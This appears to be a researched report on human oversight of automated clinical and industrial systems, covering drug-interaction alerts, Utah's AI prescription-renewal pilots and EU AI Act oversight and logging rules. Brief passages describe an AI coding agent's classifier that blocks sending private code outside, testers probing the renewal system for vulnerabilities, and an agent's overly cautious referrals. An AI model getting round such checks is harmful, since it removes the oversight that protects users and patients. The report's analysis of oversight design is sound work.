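Some hospital software is good at choosing which orders to flag. The review *Evaluating EHR-Integrated Digital Technologies for Medication-Related Outcomes and Health Equity* describes a system that raised alerts on only 0.4% of medication orders. Reviewers considered 85% of the alerts clinically valid, and the alerts influenced changes to 43% of subsequent orders. The outcome in the example above depends on how many dangerous orders the system misses, which these figures don't show. Also, 60% of the alerts came after the patient had received the drug, because the patient's condition had changed,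 so an approval step at the time of prescribing could not have caught those cases.

Keeping alerts rare doesn't guarantee that doctors will attend to them. Leuven's very severe alerts came to only about 0.9% of prescriptions, and doctors still overrode most of them. A more useful change there would be to fire the alert only when two blood thinners actually overlap. This would spare doctors thousands of interruptions and still warn them about patients due to get both.

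### Tiers, required reasons and second checks

The Leuven system already had several measures to counter inattentive approval. It reserved its most demanding alert for the most serious interactions, and required a reason and a password. The study had no comparison group, so doctors might have overridden even more alerts without these measures, but the measures were clearly not enough to make most alerts worth heeding. Only 15.6% of the doctors who answered a survey had opened an alert's detailed information in the previous three months, though 88.4% rated the system at least moderately useful. Barely a tenth of the hospital's doctors replied, so those who dislike the alerts may be underrepresented.

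Doctors can easily give a reason for overriding an alert when the system requires one. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined 7,098 alerts from a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, where doctors overrode 92.2% of them. The most common reason, in 33% of cases, was "will monitor as recommended". This may well be a good plan, but the monitoring would happen later, and the hospital has to look for the blood test or heart tracing to learn whether anyone did it.

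Pharmacists in Leuven reviewed 3,959 overrides of alerts about drug pairs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. In 146 of them, the patient's heart tracing was abnormal or nobody had recorded one while the patient was taking both drugs. Across all interactions, the pharmacists made 453 recommendations, and doctors accepted 79.2% of them, or about 360. The service needed half of one full-time post, which also covered checks on other rules. The pharmacists had more information than a second person clicking through the same pop-up would have, because they read the doctor's reason alongside the patient's record.

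This second check comes after the order, however, and the service doesn't run on Sundays. An order written late on Saturday may wait until Monday, and by then the patient may have taken several doses. The check suits interactions that cause harm over days or weeks. For a single dangerous injection, the pharmacist would have to review the order before a nurse gives the drug.

### Hard stops and delayed treatment

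A hard stop blocks a doctor's order or allows it only with someone else's permission. Poly and colleagues mention findings that hard stops may reduce inappropriate overrides, and advise hospitals to use them judiciously. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, tested an alert in a trial at two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia. It appeared when a patient was about to receive both warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause bleeding. After 57% of these alerts, doctors did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed needed treatment for four patients, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin.

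A hard stop on an AI agent is less dangerous than one on a doctor, as long as the doctor can still place the order directly. In Claude Code's automatic mode, for example, the classifier is designed never to approve sending private code or passwords outside, so a user who wants to send them has to leave that mode or run the command personally. A hospital could similarly forbid its agent to order warfarin with this antibiotic, but let a doctor who knows why the patient needs both place the order.

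### Warning signals for AI advice

The evidence that explanations reduce overreliance on AI is weak. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions, cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. The course taken by the physicians in Pakistan was not enough to prevent overreliance either.

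Telling doctors which recommendations to doubt seems more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with advice from the newer ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors, and unlike in the first trial, both groups received the faulty advice. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, and a traffic light for each case based on the average rating from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be quite small. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

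Another approach is selective prediction, in which the AI withholds its answer when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led people to miss more of the cases they were supposed to find (false negatives). A traffic light could similarly mislead doctors if the three other models share the first one's mistake, because the doctor would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

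## Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

If doctors approve most of what an AI system proposes, a regulator may want to stop requiring their approval and check the results afterwards instead. Utah is testing this with prescription renewals. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs an AI agent that interviews patients and recommends whether to renew a medicine they already take. A doctor currently approves each renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, but the state plans to phase out this requirement.

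The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed the agreement that sets the pilot's terms on 23 and 24 October 2025, though it is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can set a rule aside only if the agency that regulates the profession also signs, and each exemption covers one company for a limited time.

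### From identity check to pharmacy

A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside service, probably CLEAR or ID.me.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, and checks that the name matches.
3. The software queries Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it refers the case to a doctor.
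4. The agent asks what the medicine is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other drugs, allergies, symptoms, recent illness and laboratory tests.
5. The agent compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or refers the case to a doctor.
6. During the first phase, a Utah-licensed doctor reviews the recommendation.
7. The prescription goes to the patient's pharmacy with a label saying that it came from an AI system.

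Each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days. The agent may not start a medicine or change a dose. It must refer a case if the patient's situation falls outside the guidelines, the information conflicts, the medicine may be causing complications, or the case exceeds preset complexity thresholds, which the agreement doesn't specify. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to a doctor. The number of renewals allowed before a patient must see a clinician depends on the medicine.

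The list of eligible medicines has about 190 entries. It includes allergy tablets, vitamins, eye drops, and drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It also includes apixaban, the blood thinner in the dosing example above. Controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics are not eligible. The office has since removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets.

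### Three phases of review

The signed agreement sets out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every case, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every case, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

The office later changed the rule for leaving phase one. Each group of medicines now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. Press accounts that mention 250 prescriptions per class describe this amended rule. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says doctors review a 10% sample of cases in phase two, but the signed agreement requires them to review every case.

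Doctronic's signed agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often the agent recommends renewal and how often doctors agree. It sets no pass mark, although the office's FAQ says that a tool ordinarily has to reach a numeric agreement rate before it advances. The office therefore has to use its own judgement to decide whether Doctronic's agent advances.

The pilot was still in phase one seven months after it began, according to Fierce Healthcare. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, also says that a doctor had to approve every recommendation. Renewal without a doctor is planned but has not started, although *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) described Utah in July as letting a chatbot do this.

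The agreement's 12-month term ended in October 2026. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year, but the FAQ says the office may grant two. In late October, the FAQ still said the office would decide whether the pilot continues and didn't report a decision.

### The first five months of results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors thought 69% of the clinical referrals were appropriate and the rest overly cautious. If those shares hold for all referrals, 100 requests divide roughly like this:

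| Agent's decision | Doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Refer to a doctor | Agreed | 19 |
| Refer to a doctor | Thought it too cautious | 9 |

The six renewals in the second row matter most to the decision about the approval gate. In phase one the doctor can get the missing information before the patient receives the drug, but in phase two these prescriptions would already be at the pharmacy.

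When the first doctor wanted more information about a recommendation, a second doctor reviewed it. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals. This figure is flattering because the second review covered only disputed cases, so it could raise the approval rate but not lower it. Out of 100 recommendations, the first doctor questioned nine, and the second agreed that three of these needed more information. If second doctors reviewed all 100 and were as demanding as the first, they would also question nine, including six that the first doctor had approved. Both doctors would then have approved only about 85.

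Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with one another. That level of agreement is a sensible minimum standard, but the reviewers all relied on information the agent had gathered. If the agent never asked about a recent fall, the reviewers may not have known about it either. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system, could also have raised the agreement rate.

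The American College of Physicians (ACP) objected on similar grounds, writing that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe to use independently. Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small and the data came from Doctronic's own doctors. The state has since started an independent review.

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public. Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the office thought harm to ordinary users was unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

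The pilot also launched with little relevant evidence. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Both company founders co-wrote the study, which tested advice on new complaints, not repeat prescriptions. An analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* found meaningful safeguards in the pilot but limited evidence from before deployment, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

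### What 250 clean cases can establish

Suppose doctors review 250 independent renewals and find no serious error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁵⁰. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)²⁵⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 1.2%

A quick approximation, 3 divided by the number of cases, also gives 1.2% for 250 cases. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to one serious error in 83 renewals. The result rules out a very unsafe system but can't show that serious errors are rare.

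| True rate of serious errors | Chance of seeing none in 250 cases |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% |

Bringing the upper limit down to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean cases. Phases one and two of the original plan cover 1,250 patients, which would bring it down to about one in 420 if every case were clean.

The original rule was also weak because, with 250 patients and about 190 medicines, doctors would have reviewed an average of little more than one renewal per medicine. They could have finished phase one without reviewing any renewals of apixaban. The amended rule is better because it applies the 1.2% limit to each group. The agreement's list sorts medicines into at least nine classes, such as heart drugs and eye drops. If the groups match those classes, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group has advanced. A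 group can still combine safe and risky drugs, so its average may be good even if one of them has a problem.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If the agent makes an error about a patient's kidney disease, it may repeat the error for each of that patient's drugs. In the extreme case, 250 prescriptions from 100 patients would count as no more than 100 independent cases, and the upper limit would be about 3%.

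The doctors must also recognise every serious error they see. If they catch only half, the limit doubles:

3 ÷ (250 × 0.5) = 2.4%

Even the best reviewer cannot detect some harms. The patient in the apixaban example may feel well and report no bleeding, but need a lower dose that an outdated kidney test doesn't reveal. The agent recommends renewal and the doctor agrees. If the patient bleeds seven weeks later, the case may still appear in the published data as an agreement between the agent and the doctor.

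If Doctronic learns that a renewal has harmed a patient, it has to report the harm. But the patient may go to a hospital whose staff don't know about the pilot, and the company may never find out. The state could find more of these cases by contacting every patient when the renewed supply runs out, or by checking hospital records.

Changing the agent partway through the pilot would also weaken the evidence. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications in response to the overly cautious referrals. Doctors would then need to review a new set of cases, because the earlier results can't establish the error rate of a version that approves more.

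### The medical board's letter

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. Its letter is dated 20 April 2026 and lists 11 members. The board wrote that every refill calls for a clinical decision, because someone has to adjust doses, look for side effects and new interactions, and make sure the medicine still works. Without this review, a patient could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

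The board also objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The letter gives 6 January 2026 as the date of the agreement, but that was the day the state announced it in Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The agreement had been signed more than ten weeks earlier, so the state had time to consult the board before the announcement.

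The division and the office answered the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They refused to suspend the pilot, which they said was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that the state had no financial interest in the outcome. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and that it should make such recommendations in public meetings, and invited it to review the pilot's data and future proposals.

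This argument answers the worry about patients in phase one, but it no longer applies once doctors stop approving renewals in advance. The board's stronger objection is to the later phases, where the state can only promise to look at the evidence first. But the board describes an ideal renewal, and many real ones get much less attention, as the office pointed out a few weeks later.

Relations have since improved. The board now has a working group on AI that meets with the office regularly and comments on proposals before approval. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the office is bringing in more outside expertise.

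### Access to health records

Critics also complained that the agent lacks a patient's full medical record. Surescripts can show that a patient has been taking metformin, a diabetes drug, but not that a blood test last month found failing kidneys. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, the office considered three options:

- Doctronic must obtain the patient's record, or the patient must have a free video appointment with a clinician.
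- Doctronic must recommend one of these, but the patient can decline and give a reason.
- Nothing changes.

The office chose the second. It argued that ordinary renewals often happen without a full record too. A covering doctor may work through renewal requests without looking closely at recent tests, and telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients they barely know. In Utah, a pharmacist can give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug on file without the prescriber's permission. The office also worried about access, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider.

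A patient without a record could still have joined under the strictest option by taking the free appointment, which weakens that last argument. The office also acknowledged that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot targets.

The memorandum's main reassurance was that the list of medicines already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes metformin, statins and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The memorandum also names kidney, liver and thyroid tests among the useful information in a full record, and it proposes laboratory checks for several drugs that remained eligible. For apixaban and two similar drugs, it calls for questions about bleeding before each refill, a first supply of only 30 days, a doctor's visit at about day 90, and current test results on file. Patients on chlorthalidone,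 a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of their first refill.

These checks would help more than asking a doctor to approve the same incomplete interview, because they supply the missing information.

### A wrong renewal or a missed one

Refusing or delaying a renewal can also harm the patient. A patient who runs out of apixaban may have a stroke, whereas a few days without an allergy tablet will probably cause only sneezing. The office cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year. But people miss doses for many reasons, including cost and forgetfulness. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, and only some patients with that difficulty need a renewal.

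Suppose 1,000 patients ask for a renewal. Without the pilot, 50 of them would go without their medicine for a while, and one gap in 100 would cause serious harm. The pilot then prevents

50 × 0.01 = 0.5 serious harms.

If 1.2% of renewals are wrong and one wrong renewal in 20 causes serious harm, it also causes

1,000 × 0.012 × 0.05 = 0.6 serious harms.

At an error rate of 0.5%, it would cause only 0.25. On these invented but plausible figures, 250 clean cases can't show whether the pilot does more good than harm.

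This comparison is about whether to have the service at all. Whether to remove the doctor's approval is a narrower question, because patients in phase one already get the interview, the convenience and the renewal. They lose only the time the doctor takes. If a patient has a week of tablets left and the doctor answers within a day, the wait does no harm. An urgent case could go to the front of the queue, or the patient could ask a pharmacist for an emergency refill.

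Phase two removes the wait for a doctor's approval, but it also removes the chance to stop a wrong prescription before it is sent. It doesn't save doctors' time, which is the stronger argument for removing approval, because they still review every case. At two minutes each, 1,000 reviews take about 33 hours, which doctors could spend on sicker patients.

How much this matters depends on the drug and on how soon the later review happens. In its reply to the board, the state said that review would come "soon" after the prescription, but the agreement gives no deadline. If a doctor notices an error after a week, a patient taking the blood thinner apixaban twice a day could have taken 14 wrong doses. For a vitamin tablet, the same delay would hardly matter. Keeping prior approval longer for blood thinners than for vitamins would therefore make sense, and the group-by-group rule allows it.

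### Who is answerable

Each prescription carries the name and provider number of a licensed doctor. In phase one, that doctor or a colleague has reviewed the case. In phase two, a prescription could carry a doctor's name before any doctor has seen it. The FAQ describes such an order as approved through a protocol that physicians set for the AI.

The agreement protects that doctor from state discipline. The division won't enforce specified rules on unlawful or unprofessional conduct against a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber and relying on the AI. This protection applies only if the doctor doesn't deal directly with the patient or another provider. Licensing standards have less force when the licensing body has agreed not to enforce them, although according to the office's FAQ they remain unchanged. The division also won't treat the software's renewals as unlicensed practice,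 as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement.

Patients can still sue, because the agreement preserves every legal remedy for anyone harmed. Doctronic must cover claims against the office and the division. However, the office found a statement in the company's terms of service that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In a May memorandum, the office called for removing the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap. According to the FAQ, participating companies may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

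The FAQ also says that companies must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. The agreement Doctronic signed in 2025 has no insurance clause. A self-insured company pays claims from its own funds, so a badly injured patient could receive little if a young company failed.

Doctronic should have a good record of each renewal, because it has to log every decision the agent makes. Patients may have more trouble getting evidence, because the agreement exempts the AI from the telehealth rule that requires providers to keep medical records and make them available to the patient. Someone who wants to dispute a renewal might have to ask the company for its log.

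The FDA's role is unsettled. Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal law. The agreement leaves Doctronic to obtain any federal permits it needs and doesn't mention the FDA. The US exemption for software that advises clinicians is a poor fit for an agent that deals directly with patients, especially from phase two. The office's slides for the medical board outline a possible division of labour in which the FDA would evaluate an AI system's training and the state would supervise it in practice, somewhat like a medical residency.

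### Utah's other pilots

Utah has approved several more pilots, some with stricter terms. Legion Health's system renews psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants. In October 2026 the state announced pilots with August AI, Nolla Health and Expect Fitness. August AI's system renews prescriptions for stable adults and screens for suicidal thoughts. Nolla Health's app can prescribe acne treatment for the first time. Expect Fitness uses AI to plan pelvic-floor exercises, and physical therapists review the plans at first.

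| Pilot | What the AI may do | Review before the pharmacy | Needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 medicines | A doctor reviews every case in phase one | Office's approval; no pass mark in the signed agreement |
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric medicines | A doctor reviews the first 250 requests | Agreement above 98% |
| August AI | Renew medicines for stable adults | A licensed prescriber reviews every case at first | Benchmarks and the office's approval |
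| Nolla Health | Start or renew acne treatments | Two doctors review every case at first | Agreement of at least 95% and no missed hard stops |

According to a comparison by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion must then reach more than 99% agreement over the next 1,000 requests, which doctors review afterwards. Doctronic's published agreement rate of 91% would have been too low to pass Legion's first test or Nolla's. But passing doesn't prove that a system's true agreement rate is above the threshold. Legion's first test allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests, and a system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would still pass about 13% of the time.

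Nolla's app is riskier in principle, because no doctor has already examined the patient and chosen the drug. It scores the patient's acne from photographs of the face at five angles, then selects a cream or gel from a short list. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), two doctors will at first check every prescription in advance. In the next stage, doctors will check every case afterwards, and in the last they will check only a sample of at least 10% of cases.

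The state has limited the possible harm by barring the app from prescribing tablets, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that can cause birth defects. The app must also stop or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. The wrong cream will usually do less harm than the wrong dose of a blood thinner, so a lower required agreement rate is defensible.

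For the rule about missed hard stops, the relevant sample includes only patients whom the app should have stopped. If 300 cases include just 15 such patients and the app stops all 15, the true rate of missed stops could still be about 18%. Testers could get a better estimate by submitting many fictional patients who should trigger a stop.

Nolla's pilot can also return to prior approval. Participants in the care-pathway pilots, which include Nolla's, must report a severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours, and doctors then automatically go back to reviewing every case. Doctronic's signed agreement has no automatic return to full review, although the office can end the agreement at any time.

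## European Union rules on oversight of machinery and medical AI

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is a general law that applies its main safety duties to AI systems it classes as high-risk. People must be able to oversee and stop these systems, but the Act leaves open whether anyone has to approve an action beforehand. These duties start in August 2028 for AI built into medical devices. A 2026 amendment removed machinery from most of the Act, and machines will get their own version of the rules.

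### When AI in a product is high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists two conditions that together make AI in a product high-risk under the EU AI Act. First, the AI must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or be such a product itself. Second, the product must need a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by an independent body before sale. The Act therefore relies on existing product law to decide which machines and medical devices need closer scrutiny.

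Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it follows official European technical standards. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat AI in such a product as high-risk even if the manufacturer chooses to assess the product itself.

AI can be a safety component because of its purpose or because its failure could be dangerous. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives examples of both. A camera system that stops an industrial robot when someone enters its work area qualifies because of its purpose. Software that times a lift's doors may be there only for efficiency, but it still qualifies if a malfunction could injure a passenger.

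By this test, the agents at the Korean air-handling plant would probably not have been safety components, because a wrong setpoint could do little more than make a test chamber too damp or too warm. A similar agent in a battery factory is harder to classify, because it could spoil a batch without endangering anyone. The Act's definition of a safety component mentions danger to property, but a paragraph on AI failures, added in 2026, mentions only health and safety.

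According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), the draft guidelines require human oversight of high-risk systems, but adding a human reviewer doesn't remove a system from that category. In the United States, by contrast, a clinician's ability to review a recommendation can help keep software outside medical device law. Under the EU draft, linked agents also count as one system if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose, so a developer couldn't avoid the rules by splitting one agent into two.

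### What Article 14 requires

The Act divides duties between the provider, usually the company that develops the AI system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

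- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

These rules do not require a person to approve every action. An approval gate and a supervisor with a stop button are both ways to let people override a system. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces a recital (an explanatory passage) that refers to helping overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene".

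Article 14 requires confirmation by two people only when a remote biometric identification system, such as a camera that matches faces in a crowd, identifies someone. At least two competent people must separately verify the match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. The recital justifies the rule by citing the serious consequences of a false match. A wrong drug dose can have equally serious consequences, but Article 14 has no such rule for medicine or industrial commands. For industrial systems, IEC 62443 requires support for dual approval at its highest security level.

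The right in Article 14 to "reverse the output" is limited, because reversing a command doesn't always reverse its effect. But the article also requires oversight to be effective and to aim to prevent or minimise risks. If harm follows within a second, a provider would struggle to argue that a stop button is enough, and would need to require human approval beforehand or add an automatic safeguard.

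The requirement on automation bias is weak because people can be aware of the bias and still be misled, as the physicians trained in AI were in the Pakistani trial.

It is also unclear how an inspector would test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses methods that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a machine has a stop button, while an experiment with staged faults can measure how many operators press it in time. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum for that number.

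### Who has to keep the logs

Article 12 covers what a system must be able to record, while Articles 19 and 26 cover who keeps the records. The main duties on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and on the European Commission's *Article 26* page divide as follows:

| Duty | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Make the system able to log events automatically | Yes (Article 12) | No |
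| Keep the logs under its own control for at least six months | Yes (Article 19) | Yes (Article 26) |
| Assign oversight to competent, trained people with authority and support | No | Yes (Article 26) |
| Follow the instructions and monitor the system in use | No | Yes (Article 26) |
| Suspend use if following the instructions may create a risk, and report it | No | Yes (Article 26) |

Who controls a log depends on where the software runs. If a hospital's AI agent runs on the provider's servers, the provider may hold the record of each proposed action while the hospital holds the record of who was logged in. The hospital would need both records to establish who approved each action, so its contract should specify how it can get the provider's.

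Article 12 sets few requirements for what logs must contain. They must help people identify risks and monitor the system after sale and in daily use. The article specifies minimum entries only for remote biometric identification, including the identity of the people who verified a match. A dosing agent's log could therefore arguably comply without naming the doctor who approved the dose.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks, because many serious failures come from unclear delegation or poor oversight. This is good engineering advice but less certain as a reading of the law, because legislators required the names of reviewers for biometric systems and could have done the same for other systems.

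The six-month minimum is also short when an injury takes longer to appear or a patient takes a year to find a lawyer, but both articles require a period that suits the system's purpose.

### The 2026 Omnibus and its dates

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Parliament passed it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date it took effect.

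| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The new Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for the uses listed in Annex III, such as critical infrastructure and employment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in medical devices and most other products in Annex I, Section A |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation to apply |
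| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The high-risk duties for AI built into products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a model before that date, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting those duties, until it significantly changes the design. A medical device first sold in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without complying with Article 14. If the provider replaced the AI model inside it, there could well be a dispute over whether that was a significant change.

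The Omnibus also treats machinery and medical devices differently. For products in Section A of Annex I, the AI Act applies alongside the product's own safety law. For products in Section B, only a few of the Act's provisions apply, and the product's own law must include the AI requirements. The European Parliament and Council moved machinery from Section A to Section B and left medical devices in Section A. Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 will therefore apply directly to high-risk AI in medical devices but not in machinery.

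The Commission has to add replacement AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on human oversight, logging, quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The list leaves out Article 26, which contains the deployer's duties. A factory may therefore have no equivalent duty to assign a competent overseer to its AI or to keep the logs for six months. Workplace safety law still requires employers to provide safe equipment and train their staff, but it wasn't written to deal with AI logs.

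### The complaint about overlapping duties

Manufacturers complain that they have to satisfy two laws for the same product. Under medical device law, a company that makes an AI-controlled ventilator must already analyse the device's risks, document its design and have an outside body check it. The AI Act also requires risk management, documentation and an assessment. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that regulatory specialists at a conference called for a simpler framework for AI in healthcare products.

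The European Parliament and Council reply that the AI Act covers risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks on the model, and complements product law without duplicating it. The Act also lets a manufacturer add these risks to its existing risk and quality management systems, so the ventilator company can keep one risk file instead of two.

In principle, this answers much of the complaint. But the Commission's guidelines on how to combine the duties aren't due until 1 August 2027, so companies have to design products before they know what a combined file should contain. The legislators also accepted part of the complaint when they gave possible overlap between the two laws as a reason for moving machinery.

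The Omnibus offers a narrower remedy for medical devices and other products that stay in Section A. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit duties under the AI Act because product law already gives equal or better protection. It can limit Article 14, so even the direct duty of oversight may become narrower for some medical devices, but it can't limit Article 26.

KAN, a German occupational safety body, says in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the amendment for machinery came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that disagreement over the Annex I product list delayed a deal expected in April. The amendment gives machine makers one law to follow, but how well it protects workers depends on requirements the Commission still has to adopt.

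### What the Machinery Regulation adds

The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which replaces a 2006 directive, starts to apply about 18 months before the deadline for the extra AI requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* stresses that the regulation's essential health and safety requirements apply in full in the meantime, even though standards for AI in machinery aren't ready. Until they are, a manufacturer can use standards written for the AI Act to show that it meets the new AI requirements.

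Some of the regulation's own rules already suit AI. If machine learning gives a safety function "self-evolving" behaviour, an independent body must assess the product. The term fits a system that keeps learning after sale, but it is less clear how well it fits an agent whose AI model stays fixed between updates. A self-evolving control system must also keep the machine within its defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct it.

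Mobile machines that work without a driver must have a supervisory function. The supervisor must receive enough information remotely to know where the machine is and whether it is in danger, and must be able to stop it or bring it to a safe position. The machine may not run in autonomous mode while this function is off. Like Article 14, the rule requires supervision and a way to stop, but not approval of each movement.

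The regulation also requires records of interventions in the machine's software and of the safety software versions installed after sale, as well as records of the decisions made by software that performs a safety function. If a robot failed to stop for a worker, these records could show that someone had updated its detection software the night before, and what the software had decided. Their stated purpose is to let authorities check that the machine meets the regulation, so an injured worker may need another legal route to see them.

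### Missing logs in a compensation claim

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) could provide a route to compensation. It replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market after it takes effect. It counts software as a product, and a person injured by a defective product can claim without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They still have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, which is difficult when the evidence is in the manufacturer's logs.

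The directive therefore lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the injured person has made a plausible case. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption in each case.

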